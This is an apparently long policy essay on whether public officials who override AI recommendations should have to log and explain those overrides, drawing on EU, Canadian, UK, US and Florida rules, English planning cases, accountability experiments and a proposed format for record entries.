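The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A city that already uses a benefits system could have four more years before it must keep the logs.

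The date for Article 86 is less certain. The Omnibus did not expressly postpone it, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation seems to apply already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until then.

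The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the requirements for systems and the duties of deployers to guidance that is still to come. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on both, with particular attention to the needs of local authorities, among others. Those guidelines would be a suitable place to settle whether an override belongs in the log.

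Technical standards may have more influence on what vendors build, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on logging from the European standards bodies, has clauses on choosing which events to log and on events that help deployers monitor a system. Its only heading that mentions people reviewing a result is under remote biometric identification.

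A companion draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN's contents list for the draft includes clauses headed "Disregard" and "Override" among the functions for human intervention. Judging by their place in the document, these clauses are probably more about providing those functions than about recording their use.

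### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, and publish the results.

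The 2023 version of the directive requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where the effects can be hard or impossible to reverse. At Levels I and II, a system can decide without direct human involvement. Departments must document their systems' decisions and provide meaningful explanations. At the higher levels, a client who is refused a benefit must receive an explanation with the decision. The directive does not mention a log of overrides. GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a government wiki page, says a revised version was scheduled for late spring 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

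The questionnaire does ask whether the system lets a person override its decisions, and whether there will be a process to log overrides. A department can answer "no" and still go ahead. A "yes" adds to its mitigation score, and if that score reaches 80% of the maximum, the department may take 15% off the system's impact score.

This can have an odd effect. Suppose a system has an impact score of 52%, just above the 50% boundary between Levels II and III. The reduction brings it to

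0.85 × 52% ≈ 44%,

which is Level II. The directive then no longer requires a person to make the final decision. A promise to log overrides can thus help a department reach a level at which nobody has to be there to override anything. It is only one answer among several dozen, so it will rarely make the difference alone. Because departments publish their assessments, outsiders can at least find out whether a department promised a log, though they cannot see the entries.

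### The UK's register of tools and its test of human involvement

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that British public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools on a government website. Government policy, rather than statute, requires central departments and some associated agencies to use it. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that interact directly with the public.

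Each record describes a tool, including its purpose, its data and how people review its output. A department might write that a caseworker checks every recommendation and can reject it. That would be true whether caseworkers rejected 30% of recommendations or none. The template also has a field for how often the department uses the tool, so adding one for the override rate would be a small change.

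The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats an individual decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When such a decision has a significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. In judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far they relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of somebody's characteristics. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act does not set a minimum override rate or require a log.

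An organisation has an incentive to claim that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, because these safeguards then no longer apply. As with IPIC, the affected person may not know enough to question the claim. But data protection law requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so a regulator could ask for evidence. Records of overrides would help, as would evidence of how reviewers reached their decisions when they agreed with the system.

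### Federal agencies and Californian employers

White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for American federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and intervention, monitor the system, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. They also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The memorandum does not expressly require a log of overrides.

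California's employment rules do not mention overrides either, but they require employers to keep more of the evidence. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, along with other personnel records. This covers data that result from using the system, which should include its rankings and scores.

If a system ranks an applicant near the bottom and the employer hires her anyway, records of the ranking and the hiring decision should still be on file when a rejected applicant complains three years later. An investigator could find the override by comparing the two, although nobody was required to label it. The records are not public, and they would not show why the employer departed from the ranking.

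| Rule | Power to override | Log of overrides | Explanation | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Not expressly required | On request, for some significant decisions | Registration of certain systems |
| Canada's directive | A person must decide at Levels III and IV | The assessment asks about one | Required | Impact assessment |
| UK recording standard | The record describes human review | Not required | General account of the tool | One record for each tool |
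| UK 2025 Act | Human intervention on request after solely automated significant decisions | Not required | Information about those decisions | Not required |
| US federal memorandum | Human oversight of high-impact uses | Not expressly required | No specific duty to explain an override | Yearly inventory of uses |
| California employment rules | Not required | Not required, but outputs kept for four years | Not required | Not required |

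New Jersey's bail statute goes further than any of these rules by requiring a written explanation for an override. Form N-PX makes every vote public but compares it only with management's recommendation.

### Planning committees that reject their officers' advice

English law has faced a similar problem with recommendations made by people. Elected councillors on a planning committee decide many of the larger or more disputed building applications. A professional planning officer first writes a public report recommending approval or refusal, and the committee may disagree. The council must give reasons if it refuses permission, but since 2013 it has had no general statutory duty to give reasons for granting it.

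In *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), the council's planning committee approved a football stadium in the Green Belt, where planning policy strongly restricts building. Officers had recommended refusal, and the committee did not explain why it disagreed. The Court of Appeal held that it should have given reasons.

A resident who read the officers' report would have learned why the officers opposed the stadium, but could not have found out why the committee approved it. When councillors follow their officers' advice, readers can usually take the report as the councillors' reasoning. This is the main justification for requiring an explanation only when the committee disagrees with its officers.

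The court also thought that giving reasons can improve a decision by making people think about it more carefully, and that it helps the public see whether the decision was lawful. But it acknowledged that writing reasons takes time and that councillors may vote the same way for different reasons.

The Supreme Court considered the subject later that year in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*. The council's officers had supported a large housing scheme but recommended reducing the number of homes in a protected landscape from 521 to 365. The committee approved all 521. In the terms used for AI recommendations, the councillors modified the advice rather than rejecting it, but their change affected the most disputed part of the scheme.

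Environmental regulations already required reasons in the Dover case, but the Supreme Court also endorsed the approach taken in *Oakley*. Under that approach, a duty to give reasons typically arises when a decision goes against officers' advice, faces substantial public opposition and involves a major departure from important planning policies. Disagreement with officers is not enough by itself.

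The Dover minutes gave some of the committee's reasoning but did not adequately explain why it had rejected the officers' assessment of the harm to the landscape. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier ruling that cancelled the permission. In *State v. Baker*, by contrast, New Jersey's highest court had only told the judge to supply the missing explanation. A council that could have its whole decision cancelled has a stronger reason to explain it properly at the time.

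Another English rule might already apply to some AI recommendations. Regulations from 2014 require council officers who make certain decisions on the council's behalf, such as granting a licence, to record their reasons and any alternative options they considered and rejected. The public can normally inspect this record. If an AI system recommends refusing a licence and the officer grants it, the officer has arguably considered and rejected refusal. The record should then mention that option, although the officer might not have to say that an AI system recommended it.

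### Florida's recommended orders

In Florida, someone who disputes a state agency's action, such as revoking a professional licence, can often get a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge writes a recommended order, and the agency then issues the final order. Section 120.57 of the Florida Statutes limits how the agency can depart from the recommendation.

| What the agency wants to change | What it must do |
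|---|---|
| A finding of fact | Review the entire record and explain in detail why no competent, substantial evidence supports the finding, or why the hearing broke essential legal requirements |
| A conclusion of law within its field | Give detailed reasons and find that its own conclusion is at least as reasonable |
| The recommended penalty | Review the complete record and justify the change with references to it |

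If a nurse testifies that she gave a patient the correct dose and the judge believes her, the agency cannot reject that finding just because it finds another witness more convincing. It can disagree with the judge about what a regulation in its field means, provided it explains why.

The rule protects people against an agency that is often a party to the dispute. The judge saw the witnesses and has no stake in the result, whereas an agency free to rewrite the findings would in effect decide its own case. Florida therefore limits the agency's power to override the judge and requires it to explain any override.

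### Where the comparison with AI fails

When a committee agrees with a planning officer's report, the report usually supplies the reasons the committee leaves out, but a risk score of five out of six gives no reasons. A language model can write a rationale, but this text may not reflect what produced the recommendation, and the official may have agreed for another reason or without reading it. There is therefore less justification than in *Oakley* for leaving agreement with an AI recommendation unexplained.

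The report was also public before the committee voted, so residents could see that the decision contradicted it. If an AI recommendation stays in an internal log, outsiders do not know when a decision goes against it. A duty to give reasons would then depend on the organisation disclosing its own overrides.

Florida's rule fits even less well, because an AI system has heard no witnesses and the agency that uses it has normally chosen it. An official who interviewed the applicant has evidence that a system with access only to the file lacks, much as the Florida judge has heard testimony that the agency has not. If either the official or the system deserves deference on the facts, it is probably the official.

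The human advisers are also accountable in ways an AI system is not. Councillors can question a planning officer at the meeting, and poor advice may damage the officer's professional reputation. An AI system can generate answers to follow-up questions, but it has no reputation or job to lose, so its recommendation does not carry the same assurance.

A planning committee may reject its officers' advice on a major project a few times a year, while a caseworker may reject several AI recommendations in a morning. The English courts required reasons only for decisions with serious and lasting effects. A closer analogy for AI would be a duty to give reasons that depends on what is at stake for the person affected, whether or not the official accepted the recommendation.

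## Whether overrides should have to be explained

A rule on explanations has to specify who writes the reason, who can read it, and whether someone who agrees with the recommendation must write one too. Courts, agencies and investors have made different choices on these points.

| Case | Who explains | Who can read the reason | Does agreement need a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey bail | The judge | The defendant and higher courts | Only if the judge orders detention |
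| Kentucky bail after 2011 | A judge who requires money bail | Readers of the case file | No |
| Home Office tool | A caseworker who rejects a recommendation | The department | No |
| Polish employment offices | A clerk who changes a profile | The office, including supervisors | No |
| Antibiotic trial | A clinician who prescribes against the guideline | Colleagues who use the patient's record | No |
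| JPMorgan | A portfolio team that votes differently from the others | The firm | No |
| English planning committees | The councillors | The public | Only for a refusal, as a rule |
| Polkadot delegates | The delegate | The public | Yes, every vote needs a rationale |

Most of these rules require an explanation only when someone overrides the AI, and the reader is usually a supervisor or colleague. Polkadot's rule also covered agreement, but it let a delegate override an AI system without mentioning it. Unexplained decisions are also common where no machine is involved. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any.

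A one-sided rule favours whatever the system usually recommends, which was release in Kentucky and is enforcement at the Home Office.

### What a stated reason can achieve

A stated reason gives the affected person something to dispute. If an official refuses a grant that the AI system recommended, and writes that the applicant's builder has gone bankrupt, the applicant can show that the builder is still trading. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook that uses an AI recruitment tool as its example, tells organisations to explain to people how and why a person reached a judgement with the help of an AI output.

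That advice covers agreement as well. An applicant whose rejection followed the system's recommendation has lost just as much as one rejected through an override, and has the same need to know why. The argument therefore supports explaining decisions that harm somebody, whether or not they are overrides. If an override gives the applicant what they asked for, they have nothing to contest, although a rival applicant might.

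Explanations could also expose arbitrary or biased overrides, but finding a pattern of such overrides takes data on defendants and decisions rather than written reasons. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Written reasons may even conceal such a pattern, because judges rarely admit to an influence they know to be improper. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges and found that the judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result.

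A rule that requires reasons only for overrides also misses bias in decisions to follow the AI. In one of their experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were readier to accept advice that fit an ethnic stereotype. Reasons are more useful once somebody has found a pattern in the decisions. For example, if judges are more lenient with employed defendants, they may see a steady job as a sign that the defendant will comply. A reader can then check whether they applied this reasoning to every defendant with a job.

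The case for requiring reasons is stronger when the aim is to repair the system. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants could override demand forecasts. The overrides did harm on average, but an override can help when the person has information that the forecast lacks. A stated reason helps to distinguish a merchant who has heard that a local garage is closing from one who simply distrusts the forecast.

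The same paper mentions warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, who swapped the recommended box for a larger one. Researchers suspected that some did it to save packing effort, and few workers would type that into a form. Stated reasons probably reveal faults in the system better than they reveal faults in the staff. They also cover only the errors that somebody noticed. To find the mistakes that officials accepted, the organisation has to review cases where they followed the recommendation.

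### Whether writing reasons improves judgement

The remaining argument for requiring explanations is that people think harder when they have to give one. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this on Chinese judges with a stimulus that tended to bias their decisions. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided immediately. A compulsory pause for thought had a similar effect, so the delay may matter as much as the writing. Delegating the writing, as some judges do to their clerks, reinforced the bias, and an official who lets a language model draft the explanation is arguably delegating it too.

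Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps when people know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about capital punishment and three other political issues. Some expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose views they did not know. The rest answered anonymously. People who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved their own opinions towards them. Those who did not know thought in more complex and self-critical ways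 if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. People who had to justify a position they had already taken mostly wrote in its defence.

An override form usually doesn't meet these conditions, because it appears after the official has chosen and its likely reader is a manager who wants staff to use the system. The experiment suggests that officials would then either agree with the system or argue for a choice they had already made. However, the experiment concerned opinions on capital punishment, so its findings may not apply to checking a grant application.

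It also matters whether people answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or only for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A duty to explain is a form of process accountability.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared judging forecasters on accuracy with judging them on method. The 1,850 participants in their ten-month forecasting tournament could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a certain date. The researchers judged an outcome group on accuracy, a process group on method, including how useful other forecasters found its written reasons, and a hybrid group on both equally. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the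 worst possible. The combined forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.277, those of the hybrid group 0.297 and those of the process group 0.330.

The process group shared knowledge better, because its reasons did more to improve readers' forecasts. So explanations can be worth collecting even if they do little for the person who writes them.

Whether process or outcome accountability works better may depend on the task. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), process accountability led to better judgements in relatively simple tasks but not in more complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no significant difference overall, though process accountability did better in simple tasks and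 outcome accountability did better in complex ones. This is weak support for a general rule, because only three of the experiments used simple tasks and the results varied widely even among similar tasks.

If the pattern holds, an official who checks whether an application is complete should explain the method used, while one who predicts a defendant's behaviour should be held accountable for the accuracy of the prediction. Bail courts and similar offices often cannot measure accuracy, so an independent second assessment of some cases may be the best available substitute.

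### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

The main objection to a one-sided rule is that it makes disagreeing with a recommendation more work than agreeing. In a simple model of this effect, a reviewer thinks that the recommendation is wrong with probability q. There are only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation gives the correct decision. A correct decision is worth B more to the reviewer than a wrong one, and writing an explanation takes effort c, measured in the same units.

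Following the recommendation is worth (1 − q)B on average, and overriding it is worth qB − c. The reviewer therefore overrides when

q > 1/2 + c/(2B).

If c is 0.2B, the threshold is 0.6, so a reviewer who is 55% sure that the system is wrong will still follow it. If explaining agreement takes as much effort as explaining an override, c cancels out and the threshold returns to 0.5.

The figures are invented, but the formula shows why a short form can have a large effect. B is the value of a correct decision to the reviewer, who may care much less about it than the applicant does. If the reviewer cares half as much as in the example, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If the effort of writing the explanation is as large as B, the threshold reaches 1 and the reviewer never overrides.

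Blame can have the same effect as paperwork. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) sets out a formal model in which a person suffers an extra loss for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice, like a judge who releases somebody despite a recommendation to jail them. Such people follow the advice more often, and their decisions reveal less of what they privately know. If an override that turns out to be wrong brings an extra penalty d, and there is nothing to write, the threshold in the illustration becomes

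(B + d)/(2B + d).

This is also 0.6 when d is half of B. Disclosing overrides without reasons could therefore discourage them too.

People may find it uncomfortable to disagree with an AI that gives its reasoning, even when doing so brings no paperwork or blame. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations with reasoning influenced people's moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did, and that recommendations without reasoning had less influence.

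Defenders of one-sided rules can reply that people override too often. Green concludes from earlier research that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The share of correct advice that people followed was 67.8% with one version of the interface and 77.4% with another. The share of wrong advice that they caught was lower with the second version, at 35.4% instead of 43.8%. Because the advice was right about three times in four, the second version still led to more correct decisions, by roughly five percentage points:

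0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 ≈ 5.1.

But participants had simply agreed more, without becoming better at telling good advice from bad. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, raise the possibility that pressure likewise changes which mistakes intelligence analysts prefer to risk without making them better at reading the evidence.

The small effort of writing an explanation also deters the overrides about which reviewers are least certain, which in the illustration are those where q lies between 0.5 and 0.6. If reviewers judge their own certainty correctly, deterring one of these overrides loses at most 0.2B. If they are overconfident by 15 percentage points, these overrides would be right only 35% to 45% of the time, and deterring them would help. *Man and machine* cites research in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, so requiring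 the same effort from everybody may hold back the people whose overrides are most valuable.

There may be more reason to slow people down when they agree with a recommendation than when they override it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a web experiment with 290 people in which showing a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence they treated as sufficient, even though their performance did not change. Requiring explanations for overrides would not affect someone who stops looking too early and agrees.

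Most of this evidence concerns either accountability or machine advice, and little of it tests the two together. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), is studying how accountability for an AI tool's errors affects people's reliance on the tool, but the trial runs until December 2027.

### Reasons that are false, copied or guarded

The reason given for an override may not be the real one, or may describe something that never happens. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers checked the records of patients whose doctors had overridden drug alerts. Among the overrides the reviewers considered appropriate, doctors had promised to monitor the patient in 121 cases and did so in 43. They had promised to adjust the dose in 35 cases and did so in 21. Many of these doctors may have meant what they wrote and then forgotten.

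A doctor who leaves the explanation blank may still have had a reason. In 80 cases doctors chose "other" and typed nothing, but the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. The sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often, so the proportions may not hold for other doctors.

Copied reasons are a different problem, because they can be true but uninformative. Some of the readable texts that Alsaidan and colleagues found, such as "allowed by doctor", were no more informative than the nonsense characters. In a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Mototsugu Shiraki remarks that "clinical judgment" can justify almost any outcome in retrospect. Tetlock and Mellers describe how process accountability can become a ritual in which staff put their effort into convincing superiors that they are rigorous.

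These problems are a stronger argument against trusting the reasons staff give for overrides than against collecting them. Staff have a motive to be accurate if they know that somebody checks a few factual claims each month, such as a claim that a builder went bankrupt. Nobody can check a reason like "professional judgement" in the same way.

People may also hold back what they really think. In a simulated meeting reported in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led advertising agency staff to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An official who thinks the AI system treats rural applicants badly may write "further information considered" if the manager who bought the system will read the explanation.

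One remedy is to send candid criticism of the system to someone outside the official's line of management. Publication might also help in some cases, because the public holds mixed views. Compared with a manager who has already committed to the tool, it is more like Tetlock's audience, whose views are unknown. But officials who expect a lawsuit will probably write with the court in mind.

A truthful reason for an override can reveal private facts. Suppose an official waives a deadline because the applicant was in hospital. Publishing that reason next to the applicant's name reveals an illness, and a broad label such as "medical circumstances" reveals nearly as much. The official can give the applicant the full reason and tell the public only that there was an override. This protects privacy, but the public then cannot judge whether the official grants the same favour to everyone, so a regulator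 or auditor needs access to the full reason.

Finally, managers can use the reasons staff give to discipline them, and the Polish clerks already feared their supervisors. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, fault earlier research for overlooking what a demand for accountability signals. Staff who must explain why they disagreed with the machine, but never why they agreed, may reasonably conclude that the organisation trusts it more than it trusts them.

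Banning any use of reasons in personnel matters would go too far, because an official who repeatedly overrides recommendations to favour friends should face consequences. It would be fairer to judge bad agreements and bad overrides by the same standard. Tetlock and Mellers add that judging outcomes can protect dissenters, because people who take an unpopular position and turn out to be right get credit for it. An organisation that counts failed overrides should therefore count successful ones too.

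### Four rules compared

Suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations a month, overrides 50 of them and needs three minutes for each explanation. The table keeps the number of overrides fixed, although the rules would probably change that number. The thresholds come from the illustration, with c set to 0.2B.

| Rule | Reasons per month | Writing time | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides only | 50 | 2.5 hours | 0.60 |
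| Reasons for every decision | 1,000 | 50 hours | 0.50 |
| Reasons for overrides and a random 10% of agreements | 145 | About 7 hours | 0.59 |
| Disclosure of the override without a reason | 0 | None | 0.50, or higher if failed overrides attract blame |

Requiring reasons only for overrides is sensible where independent evidence shows that most overrides are mistakes, as with antibiotics prescribed for viral infections. It is also defensible where the recommendation comes with public reasons that can serve as the reasons of anyone who agrees with it, as a planning officer's report usually does. An AI system that has been in use for six months and whose error rate nobody has measured meets neither condition.

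Requiring officials to explain every decision suits cases that are few and serious, such as detention or the removal of a child. It removes the penalty for disagreeing with the system and gives the person affected an explanation, which they need whether or not the official followed the recommendation. At 1,000 decisions a month, most of the explanations would soon be copies of one another. An office can reduce their number by requiring them only for decisions that go against the person concerned, whatever the system recommended.

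Sampling agreements is the natural compromise for routine casework, mainly because it can reveal mistaken agreements. If 5% of the 950 agreements were mistakes, a sample of 95 would contain about five of them, and an independent reader would have a chance to find them. The sample hardly changes the incentive to agree, since nine agreements in ten still need no explanation. An office that wants to remove this incentive could require explanations for a random 10% of all decisions, including overrides. That takes only 100 explanations a month and brings the threshold back to 0.5, but leaves about 45 of the 50 overrides unexplained.

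Officials should know in advance that any case may be chosen, but they should not learn which cases are chosen until they have decided them. If the software shows the selection earlier, officials can think carefully about those cases and rush the others.

Disclosing an override without giving a reason suits decisions that people make in large numbers and do not normally have to justify to outsiders, such as most shareholder votes. The Kentucky pension fund's report shows that this takes little more than an extra column. It also suits votes by a group whose members agree on the result for different reasons, and cases where any honest reason would expose somebody's private life. Readers can still calculate how often people override the system and in which direction. Disclosure alone is not enough for a decision that takes away somebody's benefits or liberty, because the person affected would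 learn that an official had rejected a favourable recommendation but would not know what to dispute.

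## What an entry in the record should contain

A stated reason is hard to judge without the rest of the entry. Suppose the grants board's seven members vote openly on the community hall and approve the grant by four votes to three, although the AI system recommended against it. A complete entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry | When outsiders can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the city pay 60,000 towards a new roof for the community hall? | At once |
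| System | Grant assessment tool, version 4.2, instructions of 3 April | At once; the text of the instructions after the funding round |
| Recommendation | Against. Produced on 12 May at 10:14, visible to members from 14:30 on 14 May | With the result |
| Evidence supplied | Application, budget and one builder's quote. The applicant's letter of 13 May came too late | List at once; documents for auditors only |
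| Final vote | For, by 4 to 3, on 14 May at 15:10 | At once, with names |
| Does it differ? | Yes. Four members departed from the recommendation | At once |
| Authority | The board, by simple majority, until payment on 1 June | At once |
| Reasons | Two members: the applicant has replaced the builder. One: the hall is the district's only emergency shelter. One: none given | At once, without private details |
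| Reruns and changed instructions | An earlier run failed on an unreadable scan and gave no recommendation. No changes to the instructions | At once; all output for auditors |
| Corrections | 20 May: the clerk changed the amount from 50,000 to 60,000. The first version remains available | At once |

The entry gives the question in full because the system and the board may have considered different ones. If the system assessed whether the application met the written criteria, and the board decided whether to spend the money, they can give opposite answers and both be right.

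The version number helps anyone who wants to challenge the decision. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can contest a decision only if the same inputs still produce the same output when they challenge it, so agencies need version control and thorough records. A language model often cannot reproduce an output, because its answers vary between runs and its vendor may withdraw it, so the board should also keep the original output.

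An entry should record both when the system produced the recommendation and when members saw it, because they may see it long afterwards or earlier than the organisation intended. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could choose whether to write each report with AI-supported software. The AI's "normal" label was already visible in their list of cases, and some used the software for the "normal" scans and another program for the rest. A record that began when they opened the AI software would have put the start of the AI's influence too late.

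The evidence field best explains this override. The letter about the new builder arrived a day after the system made its recommendation, so the two members who cite it may not disagree with the system's assessment of the old quote. In a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the founders of Proxywise describe a more detailed version of this field, in which their software supports its key factual claims with verbatim quotations from company filings.

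In a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Royce Priem points out that later documentation cannot reconstruct what a person saw or whether they could still intervene. The authority field therefore includes a deadline. A vote at 15:10 would mean little if the city had already paid or refused the applicant at noon. The *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems* would also have required the identity and role of everyone involved in a decision. For the board, this would include the clerk who ran the system, since the clerk could also have rerun it.

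If there were no reruns, the clerk should write "none", because a blank could also mean that nobody checked. A correction should be a dated addition with the name of the person who made it, and the old text should stay readable. If a detail in the old text must be removed, such as a home address, the clerk can delete it and note the deletion. A second vote on the same grant needs its own entry with a link to the first entry.

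### What to publish, and when

Most of these fields can go into the minutes immediately. If the board holds back the recommendation until the vote closes and publishes only its hash in the meantime, it should add random characters to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone can hash "for" and "against" and see which one matches.

The system's instructions could reasonably be published later, since applicants who know them could tailor their wording to it. The entry should state the release date, or the delay may never end. Auditors need the full instructions from the start, along with the documents, the output of every run and any initial views that members recorded.

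A decision on somebody's housing support involves a great deal of personal data, unlike a grant to a community hall, so the person concerned should receive the entry, auditors should have access to it, and the public should get only totals. Removing the name is often not enough, because neighbours in a small town may recognise "a wheelchair user with three children".

Totals can reveal personal facts too. If an office reports two applications from refugees and two overrides, anyone who knows the applicants can tell that both recommendations were overridden. The office can combine small groups or report over longer periods, but readers may still subtract one total from another. For example, subtracting the January to March totals from the January to April totals gives the figures for April.

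A secret ballot limits the entry more severely. When there are only two options and the recommendation is public, a note that a member departed from it reveals that member's vote. The board can then publish only the recommendation and the count, and even the count reveals every vote if the result is unanimous. Members could submit reasons without names, though in a group of seven their colleagues may recognise the writing. If the ballot is also secret from auditors, nobody can calculate how often each member overrides the system.

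When a board votes openly, its members may not share one reason for the decision. Only two of the four members who approved the hall mentioned the new builder. If the clerk wrote that "the board overrode the recommendation because the applicant has replaced the builder", the entry would wrongly imply that a majority gave that reason. A more accurate entry lists each reason with the number of members who gave it. If the law requires a reason from the board as a whole, the members can vote on a written statement of reasons.

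Individual members' departures from the AI recommendation also deserve an entry when the board as a whole follows it. If one more member had voted against the grant, the board would have followed the recommendation, but three members would still have departed from it.

### Recording a view before showing the advice

If a member sees an AI recommendation of "against" and then votes against, nobody can tell whether the member would have voted that way anyway. A short note of the member's view, written before the recommendation appears, would help answer that.

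Forensic scientists have a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners start with the evidence itself and see other relevant information only afterwards. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI's greater use of this approach partly to its misidentification of a man named Mayfield, in which circular reasoning played a role.

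Wrong AI advice can strongly affect experts who see it before forming their own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong advice cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5% in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Experiments that vary the order have had less dramatic results. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight had to record their own diagnosis first.

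| | AI shown at once | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

Recording a view before seeing the AI's advice made the radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 first diagnoses. Even when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they revised it only about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. With so few participants, the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Among the earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review, one found that people relied less on wrong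 advice when they answered first, one found marginally better predictions, and one found no difference.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a larger trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. On difficult diagnostic cases, doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% if they answered first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who answered first. The doctors who answered first were willing to reconsider, and their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

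These doctors had to paste their answers into the system, which was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that it did not always do so, and that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis. A board that records first views should therefore lock them and keep them out of the system's input.

On this evidence, recording a view first does not reliably make decisions more accurate, and it may waste good advice. The better argument for it is that it lets an organisation measure how far the advice moved people. If the recommendation is an amount, the measure is

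weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (recommended amount − first amount).

If an official would have granted 60,000 but settles on 80,000 after seeing a recommendation of 100,000, the advice has a weight of 0.5, because the official moved half of the way toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found an average weight of 0.51 and reported that advice influenced them more under time pressure. The weight cannot be calculated when the official's first view equals the recommendation, and it does not show whether the change improved the decision.

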